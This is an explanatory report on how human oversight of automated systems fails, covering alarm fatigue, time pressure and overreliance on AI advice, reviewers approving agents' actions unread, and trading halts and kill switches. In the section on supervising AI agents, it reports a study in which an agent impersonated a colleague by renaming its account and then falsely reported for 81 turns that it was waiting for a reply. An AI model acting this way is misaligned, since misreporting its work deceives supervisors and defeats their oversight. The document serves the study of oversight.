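In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. If a quarter of alarms are genuine and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to a quarter of all alarms will, on average, miss three quarters of the genuine ones.

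Citigroup's traders had reason to expect false alarms. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader on the same desk closed a warning in the same kind of pop-up in November 2020. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, an internal audit had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate.

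The number of warnings also made them hard to use. Reading all 711 lines at one second each would have taken about 12 minutes, whereas a single line showing the basket's total value could have revealed the error immediately.

### Working at night

People who monitor always-on software get tired overnight, and fatigue impairs their performance. Dawson and Reid (1997) kept 40 people awake and tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours without sleep, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal driving limit in many countries. After 24 hours, the equivalent level was about 0.10%.

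Most night workers have slept during the day, so this experiment overstates the effect of an ordinary shift. But Folkard and Tucker (2003) reviewed data on industrial accidents and injuries and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. A company that trades or takes calls around the clock therefore needs more people at night than during the day to get equally good supervision, but it usually has fewer.

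### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face several of these problems at once. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that automatic checks caught in two others, and contained an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They moved on once the code had passed and they were satisfied with it.

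They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. For 34 of the 43 errors they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others. This does not prove that spending longer would have helped, since some of the extra time probably went into making the repairs.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. In tasks right after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument, because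 people who leave their programming to agents lose practice in the skill they need to find the agents' errors.

Outside the laboratory, some users stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, because asking could mean hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it might show the command that runs a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver. A company that takes them as a sign of trust could end up giving the agent more authority because its users are tired of reviewing requests.

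People who approve an AI agent's actions automatically can still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt agents more often. They may have learned when an agent needs watching, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

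An agent's error can also stay hidden for most of a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically arose about a fifth of the way through, and another two thirds of the run passed before it became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A human supervisor would have had to pick that evidence out of the log, much as Knight's staff would have had to pick out the emails about Power Peg.

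Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who glanced at those reports would have seen nothing unusual.

Reviewers can start approving actions without checking them long before any failure gets through, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful and a reviewer approves 500 a week without reading them. About 60% of weeks would pass without a harmful action, and in those weeks the reviewer's results would look as good as a careful colleague's. An organisation can detect this by having people judge past cases with ample time and comparing what they catch with what reviewers catch under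 their normal load. The same paper recommends reserving some decisions for people, which keeps them in practice. Planting errors could also help, because reviewers would then see faults more often.

### Would more time have helped?

| Cause | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fading during a long watch | No sign, since positions grew from the open | No sign, since the covering desk had only just taken over |
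| Rare faults | Likely, in emails that staff rarely needed to read | Likely, in warnings that were usually harmless |
| Loss of understanding | Clear, since technicians removed the working code | Clear, since the covering desk looked for a cause outside the bank |
| Alarm floods | Partial, with 97 emails but no real alarm | Clear, with 711 warnings and one button |
| Night work | No | No, though staff were on leave |
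| Lost skill | Possible, since Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years | No evidence |

The Citigroup trader had enough time when the warnings appeared. No order could reach the market until the trader clicked, and the regulators mention no deadline. The trader may still have felt hurried because the bank needed the sale to offset a client's trade, and experiments can test how such pressure affects a single decision. But the screen showed a misleading figure and most of the warnings were out of sight, so the trader could easily have clicked even after a longer pause.

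Time did help once the selling had begun. The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so by the time the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. The trader acted within those 14 minutes because the risk screen did not match what the trader specifically expected to see. The covering desk had hundreds of alerts in the same period but did not connect them with the falling market.

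Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the open. Earlier emails would not have helped, because the staff ignored the ones they got. After the open, every extra minute of investigation allowed more faulty trades. The technicians needed either to know which server was at fault or to have instructions to disconnect the router before they knew. A kill switch alone would not have provided those instructions. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and Knight had several days to do one before the new code went into use.

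## Does a reviewer with less time make worse decisions?

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence until it points strongly enough to one of them. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, with random noise of size s. When it reaches a boundary at distance a on either side, the person gives the answer on that side. The chance of a wrong answer is

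1/(1 + exp(2av/s²)),

and the mean time to a decision is

(a/v) × tanh(av/s²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Someone in a hurry can finish sooner by moving the boundaries closer, which means acting on weaker evidence. If v and s are both 1, the model gives these results, with time in arbitrary units:

| Distance to the boundary | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |
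| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |

Saving the same amount of time adds more errors when the person is already deciding quickly. Per unit of time saved, lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 adds about three times as many errors as lowering it from 2 to 1.

Time pressure may also change v. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which uses the model to simulate people solving maths problems under time pressure, notes that this pressure can improve focus but can also cause anxiety and worsen performance. More time helps only if the evidence points to the right answer. The Citigroup trader's screen showed −58,000,000, which looked correct, so a longer look at that figure would only have made the trader more confident. In the model, misleading evidence has a negative v. With v at −1, a hasty decision (a = 0.5) is wrong 73% of the time and a careful one (a = 2) is wrong 98% of the time.

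### What advice adds to the model

The model describes a person who judges the evidence without advice, but a reviewer also sees the machine's answer and can copy it without looking at anything else. One simple way to include the advice is to start the evidence closer to the recommended answer. Suppose it starts 0.3 closer, a made-up number, and v and s are still 1.

| Distance to the boundary | Errors without advice | Errors with correct advice | Errors with wrong advice |
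|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 8% | 62% |

The advice has the same strength in every row, but it influences a hurried reviewer far more because it covers a larger share of the distance to the boundary. If the machine is right nine times out of ten, the most hurried reviewer errs in 13% of cases with advice and 27% without it. So advice can make hurried people more accurate overall while also leading them to accept many of the machine's mistakes. An experiment that reports only accuracy would not show the second effect.

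This version assumes that the advice comes first. Someone who has already decided when it arrives needs a reason, and some time, to reconsider.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest increase in overreliance. In the study, 316 people solved online logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, with all the rules on the screen. Some participants saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, although they could take longer. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when it had not recommended the best medicine.

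| Type of help | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

With the timer running, people who were shown the advice right away copied many more of its mistakes, but their accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy fell far more among people without advice. The head-start model predicts this pattern.

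An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 56% with the timer and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If reviewers at work do the same, they may not return to careful checking in a quiet hour after a busy one.

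*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) also compared early and late advice. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the automated advice came before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance as much as it did for people working without advice. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only for people without advice. In most cases, people and the automation together did worse than the automation would have alone.

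Later papers cite this experiment for different conclusions about overreliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case in which people relied less on automation under time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that participants agreed with many of the automation's wrong recommendations. Both could be true, but if they are, the experiment is poor evidence that time pressure increases overreliance.

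The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision loses time. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people did spatial puzzles and estimated how many objects they saw. They answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The effect of having less time to look at the problem depended on the task, but people who had longer to consider the suggestion were more likely to follow it, probably because changing an answer takes more work than keeping it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites research that found the opposite, that people with enough time after the advice were less likely to follow it blindly.

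Asking reviewers for their own answer first can introduce errors even without a deadline. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of delaying a machine-learned model's advice on whether two photographs showed the same person. Some of these reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A bank that makes reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's may therefore find that they accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

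### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were members of the public, but Rosbach's group tested 28 people who worked in pathology. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a machine-learning model's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

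An estimate counted as a serious mistake if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Half of these cases came from rounds with the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more common. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to settle whether time pressure makes the errors larger. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice corrected a wrong answer.

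The full set of estimates gives firmer evidence that experts gave the AI's advice more weight when hurried. On average, they moved 54% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's with the countdown, and 48% without it. For example, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would answer 30.8% with the countdown and 29.6% without it. This difference is small and would change a decision only near a threshold.

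The experts' average error was 15.3 percentage points when they were hurried and worked alone, 13.6 when they worked alone but had time, and 12.2 when they were hurried but had the AI. Going by these averages, the AI's help reduced error more than extra time did. However, everyone did the round with AI second, on the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that experts followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their own wrong estimate. This tendency was weaker under time pressure, so the countdown may have helped in this respect.

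### Visible clocks and military decisions

A deadline can make people rush more than they need to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from a machine-learned model. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. In one condition, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 without a limit, and their accuracy fell. They also seemed worse at telling good advice from bad, but only the fall in accuracy was statistically clear. Reviewers in a control room that displays a countdown to encourage punctuality may therefore check less thoroughly than the deadline allows.

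In a 2024 study, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. When participants had 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and, according to Salatino and colleagues, noticed fewer of its errors. Showing more of the reasons for the advice improved decisions at both speeds but did not remove the harm from hurrying. This suggests that explanations can't be relied on to make up for a short decision window, since people also need time to read them.

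Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels play drone operators deciding whether to attack. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds, and in some rounds an AI made a recommendation before they decided. The researchers expected participants to rely too much on the AI more often when they had less time, but they reported only how often participants attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice. The attack rate depended on the scenario, and the published analysis reports no effect of the time limit. In the clear-cut scenarios, participants attacked 96% of the time when an attack was justified and 2% when it was not, so there was little room for the time limit to affect their decisions.

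Participants did feel less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with four. The AI lowered the average more, from 75 without it to 69 with it. Both changes are small, and a person who feels slightly less responsible may still decide just as well.

| Experiment | Less time compared with more | Did people accept more wrong advice when hurried? |
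|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Timer or no timer | Yes, when the advice came with the puzzle |
| Swaroop and colleagues, same people | Timer on and off | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | Yes, they noticed fewer errors |
| Haduong and Smith | 30-second bonus limit or none | Possibly, but accuracy fell more clearly |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | Not more often, but with larger errors |
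| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Disputed |
| Cao and colleagues | Less or more time to consider the advice | They followed advice less, whether right or wrong |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 seconds | Not reported |

The evidence that hurry lowers accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it increases overreliance, but some researchers already treat the second effect as established. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much programmers rely on AI, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 four hours. The measure passes only if the one-hour group scores higher. If hurry doesn't always increase reliance, a good measure could fail this test.

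### When following the machine more is an improvement

Whether time pressure worsens a reviewer's decisions depends partly on how reliable the machine is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) reports an experiment in which people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Under time pressure they relied on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. A later paper, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), explains that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a good aid, and so did worse than the aid alone. It also reports that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to see.

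A more recent experiment fits this pattern. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told them so. The verdicts improved accuracy most under the shortest time limits, but people still did worse on average than the system alone, and wrong verdicts made them less accurate at every time limit. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit, so the experiment is much better evidence of how people use correct advice than of how they catch errors.

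Accuracy is the wrong goal if the reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a system is right in 92 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 75, with independent errors and only two possible answers. The reviewer would catch six of the system's eight mistakes but would be wrong in 23 cases that the system gets right. A reviewer who always agreed with the system would raise their accuracy from 75% to 92% but catch none of its mistakes, so the company would be paying for a human check that changed no decisions. The check improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell when to overrule the system, which is hard to do in two seconds.

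### Patent examiners who lost hours

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a 2017 study, cited by Naito, in which the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual US patent examiners through a series of promotions. The examiners, who had no AI advising them, searched less and granted more patents after promotions cut their hours per application.

The study compares examiners with their earlier selves, so the result can't simply come from senior examiners being more lenient people. But promotions are not random, and they bring other changes, such as more experience and independence. Experience should help an examiner work faster without making worse decisions, so it would tend to hide the harm from lost time. Independence might make an examiner more lenient even with the same hours.

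The examiners' mistakes were mostly patents they should have rejected. To reject an application, an examiner has to find a reason, usually an earlier invention, and write it down. Granting a patent takes less work, so an examiner who runs out of time has an incentive to grant it. Hurry probably pushes other reviewers towards the easier answer too. For someone who approves an AI agent's actions, the easier answer is usually to click "approve", but for the officials who had to write a flood alert from scratch, it was to send nothing.

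### Easier review and shortened review

A review can also get faster because the work has become easier. In the drift-diffusion model, a deadline moves the boundary closer, while a clearer display raises v, the rate at which useful evidence arrives. If the boundary starts at a distance of 1, halving that distance cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.23 but raises errors from 12% to 27%. Doubling v instead cuts the mean time to 0.48 and errors to 2%.

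*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to make a court's review easier. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, in this case usually over a debt. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each request, although the files are about 55 pages long. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

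They built a language-model tool that goes through the legal requirements in a fixed sequence. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the passages that support it. People set the steps in advance, so the tool is not an AI agent. A reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted in the original file.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students were randomly assigned to review 12 cases each with or without the tool. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements (6% in relative terms) and took 26% less time. The tool saved the most time where a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved less time on judging whether the company suing had proved that it owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and that saving was not statistically significant. Students accepted some of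 the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most.

Both groups had up to ten minutes per case. By the study's averages, a full case took about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 with it, so the tool brought a fairly thorough review close to the time the court's attorneys have. It is unknown whether the tool would work as well under a strict four-minute limit. Worledge and colleagues expect that unassisted reviewers would miss more under such a limit, but people using the tool might also stop opening the quotations. When the ten minutes ran out, the study's website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

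Helping people find errors faster doesn't always help them find more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, which was useful. They also felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

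Reviewers can also speed up because they trust the machine too much, even without a deadline or a better display. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they actually were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

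Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error and κ is five minutes. A ten-minute check leaves 1.4% of drafts wrong. Cutting the check to five minutes raises this to 3.7%. If links to the sources reduce the average time to find an error to two minutes, a five-minute check leaves only 0.8% wrong. A manager who looks only at the time per case can't tell these two five-minute checks apart, although one lets through more than four times as many errors as the other.

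### Would traders and emergency managers react the same way?

None of the people in these experiments was a trader or an emergency manager. The nearest evidence on emergency workers concerns stress in general. *From 911 to Hospital* refers to an experiment, published in 2012, in which Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues had 22 paramedics each treat a simulated cardiac patient in a calm scenario and in a stressful one. The paramedics performed worse overall under stress, and afterwards they recorded more details that had not been part of the case. They had no AI advice, and the experiment did not separate a lack of time from other sources of stress. The Copenhagen trial did test dispatchers on live emergency calls, but it varied whether they saw an alert, not how long they had to decide.

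Experience probably offers some protection. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the job gave the AI less weight. Moving up one experience group, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a fall in reliance about as large as the rise caused by the countdown. But relying less on a machine doesn't necessarily mean catching more of its errors, and Hua and colleagues cite research in which professionals who compared faces at work did no better than beginners.

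The laboratory deadlines also applied to each case separately, whereas most reviewers feel hurried because other cases are waiting. Rosbach and colleagues make this point about their own experiment, noting that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of samples they have to assess. A reviewer with a queue can skip an easy case and spend longer on a hard one. Participants who get ten seconds for every image can't do that, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm from a busy day.

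Another difference is that the advice in the laboratory failed far more often than it would in practice, which probably makes the results too optimistic. It was less than ideal in 40% of the alien puzzles and wrong in half of the hotel reviews. A trading firm would not use software that failed so often, and its staff might see a serious error once a year. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so hurried staff could do worse than hurried volunteers who expect frequent errors.

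Finally, the volunteers could use extra time only to look longer at the same screen. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) suggests giving people more time when the AI is least confident, on the reasoning that this helps if they know something the AI does not. Swaroop and colleagues report that the extra time brought people's answers closer to their own knowledge. A flood official with ten spare minutes can phone someone beside the river, and a trader can ask the client whether a huge order is real. If they get an answer, it may be much more useful than another ten minutes studying the alert.

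## Do trading pauses and kill switches give people enough time to intervene?

A trader who wants ten minutes to phone a client can get them only if the order has not yet left the firm or if trading stops. Regulators have rules for both cases. Most of the safeguards act automatically at thresholds people set in advance, and all of those described here are rule-based.

### Which devices wait for a person?

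In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares, without anyone's approval, when the S&P 500 index falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes. Neither of these halts applies after 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The Limit Up-Limit Down plan sets price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the best offer falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the listing exchange automatically pauses trading in the share for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. Smaller companies and cheap shares have wider bands. Because the band moves with the average, a share can lose 20% over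 an afternoon without a pause if it falls slowly enough, though a slow fall also gives people more time to react.

Other limits apply before an order reaches the exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The SEC lets each firm set its own limits. Staff can take as long as they want to review a blocked order, because nothing has been traded. But a limit on single orders does little to stop a program that sends thousands of small ones, so the rule also requires a limit on the total.

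The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018, and the UK kept them when it left the EU. They require similar limits and a throttle that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff must watch the trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Each firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange.

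| Device | What starts it | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Automatic, at 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Pause in a single share | Automatic, after 15 seconds at the limit | 5 minutes or more |
| Limit before an order leaves the firm | Automatic | No deadline |
| RTS 6 throttle | Automatic, but a person must restart the strategy | No deadline |
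| RTS 6 alert | Automatic, but a person must respond | None, since trading continues |
| Kill function | Usually a person | None before the decision |

Five seconds is quick for an alert, but a person then needs time to understand it. At the rate Knight Capital's router was trading in 2012, it would have made 7,500 trades before such an alert appeared. The regulation requires firms to have a kill function but does not specify when to use it. Compliance staff must at all times have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. A firm that wants a fast response could have software trigger the kill function at a set loss and let people decide when to resume trading.

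Cancelling orders also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, which may take more thought than activating the kill switch.

### Four halts in New York and two bad days in China

The US market-wide circuit breaker has stopped trading on four days under its current thresholds, all in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

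| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

In 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the four halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. The index never reached the 13% threshold, which fits that conclusion, but on three of the four days it closed lower than when the halt began. With only four cases, and no market that went through the same mornings without a halt, nobody can say how far prices would otherwise have fallen.

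Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. Investors had had all night to read the news and think, and many still wanted to sell. For example, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a full percentage point on Sunday 15 March, and the breaker tripped one second after trading began on Monday.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It took effect in January 2016 and paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%. A 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1 p.m., and it reached the 7% threshold about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of the opening, and that half hour included the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said its drawbacks had outweighed its benefits.

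Investors had reasons to sell besides the breaker. They were worried about the currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Bargain hunters also had a reason to wait, because Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them. But the gap between the breaker's two thresholds was itself a design fault.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and so bring the halt about. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a price moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and its changes over the next half hour have a standard deviation of s. The chance that it touches a threshold d below its present level within that time is

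2 × (1 − Φ(d/s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a turbulent day, s might be 2%.

| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt within half an hour |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.3% |
| 4 points | 5% |
| 2 points | 32% |
| 1 point | 62% |

Suppose selling immediately costs a trader 0.5% through a worse price, while being trapped by a halt would cost 2%. Selling early is cheaper once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%, which happens when the market is about 2.3 points from the threshold. When Chinese trading resumed after the first pause, the market was only two points from closing for the day, so such a trader would have sold immediately. In New York, the next threshold after 7% is six points further down and brings only another 15-minute halt. These costs are invented, but the comparison suggests that a second threshold should be far from the first.

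*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), models a market in which the prospect of a trading halt makes one more likely, even though no one panics or makes a mistake. Optimistic investors borrow from more pessimistic ones to hold more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts under control by selling a little whenever the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, and a large enough drop before trading resumes would ruin them. They therefore pay off their debts before the price reaches the level that triggers a halt, and at that level the pessimists alone set the price. Everyone can foresee this, so prices are lower and more volatile well before the halt, and the halt becomes more likely.

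In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, so it describes China's 7% threshold better than a 15-minute halt, after which a borrower can trade again. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein (1991) also made a respectable argument for halts. They pointed out that buyers stay away from a collapsing market partly because they can't tell what price they will pay, and that a halt followed by an auction lets them specify one.

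Tests on real markets have to separate a magnet from plain arithmetic, since a price near a threshold is more likely to reach it even if nobody hurries. The evidence is mixed:

- In Taiwan, where shares could then move at most 7% a day, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak signs of this at the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash.
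- Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders in New York hurried to trade before the market closed early on 27 October 1997. An older version of the breaker had paused trading that afternoon when the Dow Jones index was down 350 points. After the pause, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes.
- Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction of about five minutes.
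- Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found none in Japanese share futures in Osaka, but traders moved to Singapore, which had looser limits on the same contract, as the Osaka limit came near.

It makes sense that the effect is weak where a halt is short or traders can go elsewhere, because being trapped then does them little harm. But the Osaka result is less reassuring for regulators, because an exchange that halts trading on its own may only shift the selling elsewhere.

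### What can anyone do in five minutes?

Traders can still revise their orders during a halt, as they could in the five-second pause of 2010. Corwin and Lipson (2000) studied halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange and found that new orders and cancellations both rose sharply. Orders sent during the halt made up a large part of the order book at the reopening. So people, or their programs, use a pause to replace old prices with new ones.

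It is doubtful that trading pauses calm traders down. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared trading halts in New York with similar price moves that had not led to a halt. On the first full day of trading after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the comparable moves, and volatility was 50–115% higher. Exchange officials chose when to call those halts, so they may have picked the more troubled shares. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the automatic five-minute pauses that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. The possibility of a pause also changed how traders behaved beforehand.

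A five-minute halt may be long enough to review a single order. A trader can check whether the company has issued a statement and whether software at the trader's own firm is causing the price to fall. In a 15-minute halt, a fund manager might spend three minutes finding out why trading has stopped, five reaching a client and five agreeing on a bid, which leaves two to enter it. Neither halt is long enough for an investment committee that needs a day or for officials who need three hours to arrange a loan.

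Pausing many shares one at a time can also make securities harder to value. On the morning of 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. With some of those shares paused, arbitrageurs could not calculate a fund's value or protect themselves. Some funds reopened at bad prices and were promptly paused again. The S&P 500 fell about 5% at its worst, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker that would have paused all trading together.

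### Slowing the market down

An exchange can also slow trading without stopping it. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Its own computers receive price changes from other exchanges without that delay, so they can update certain waiting orders before a faster trader trades against them at an old price. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, found that trading costs fell after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

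In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders by a random one to three milliseconds but exempted certain waiting orders. Researchers disagree about the effect. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) concluded that the delay helped fast firms on Alpha, which could withdraw their offers before delayed orders arrived, and hurt traders on other exchanges. Anderson and colleagues (2018), at the Bank of Canada, found no effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

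Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They examined brief price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only seven in 2011, as firms traded faster, yet the profit from each gap hardly changed. They concluded that the problem was processing orders one at a time.

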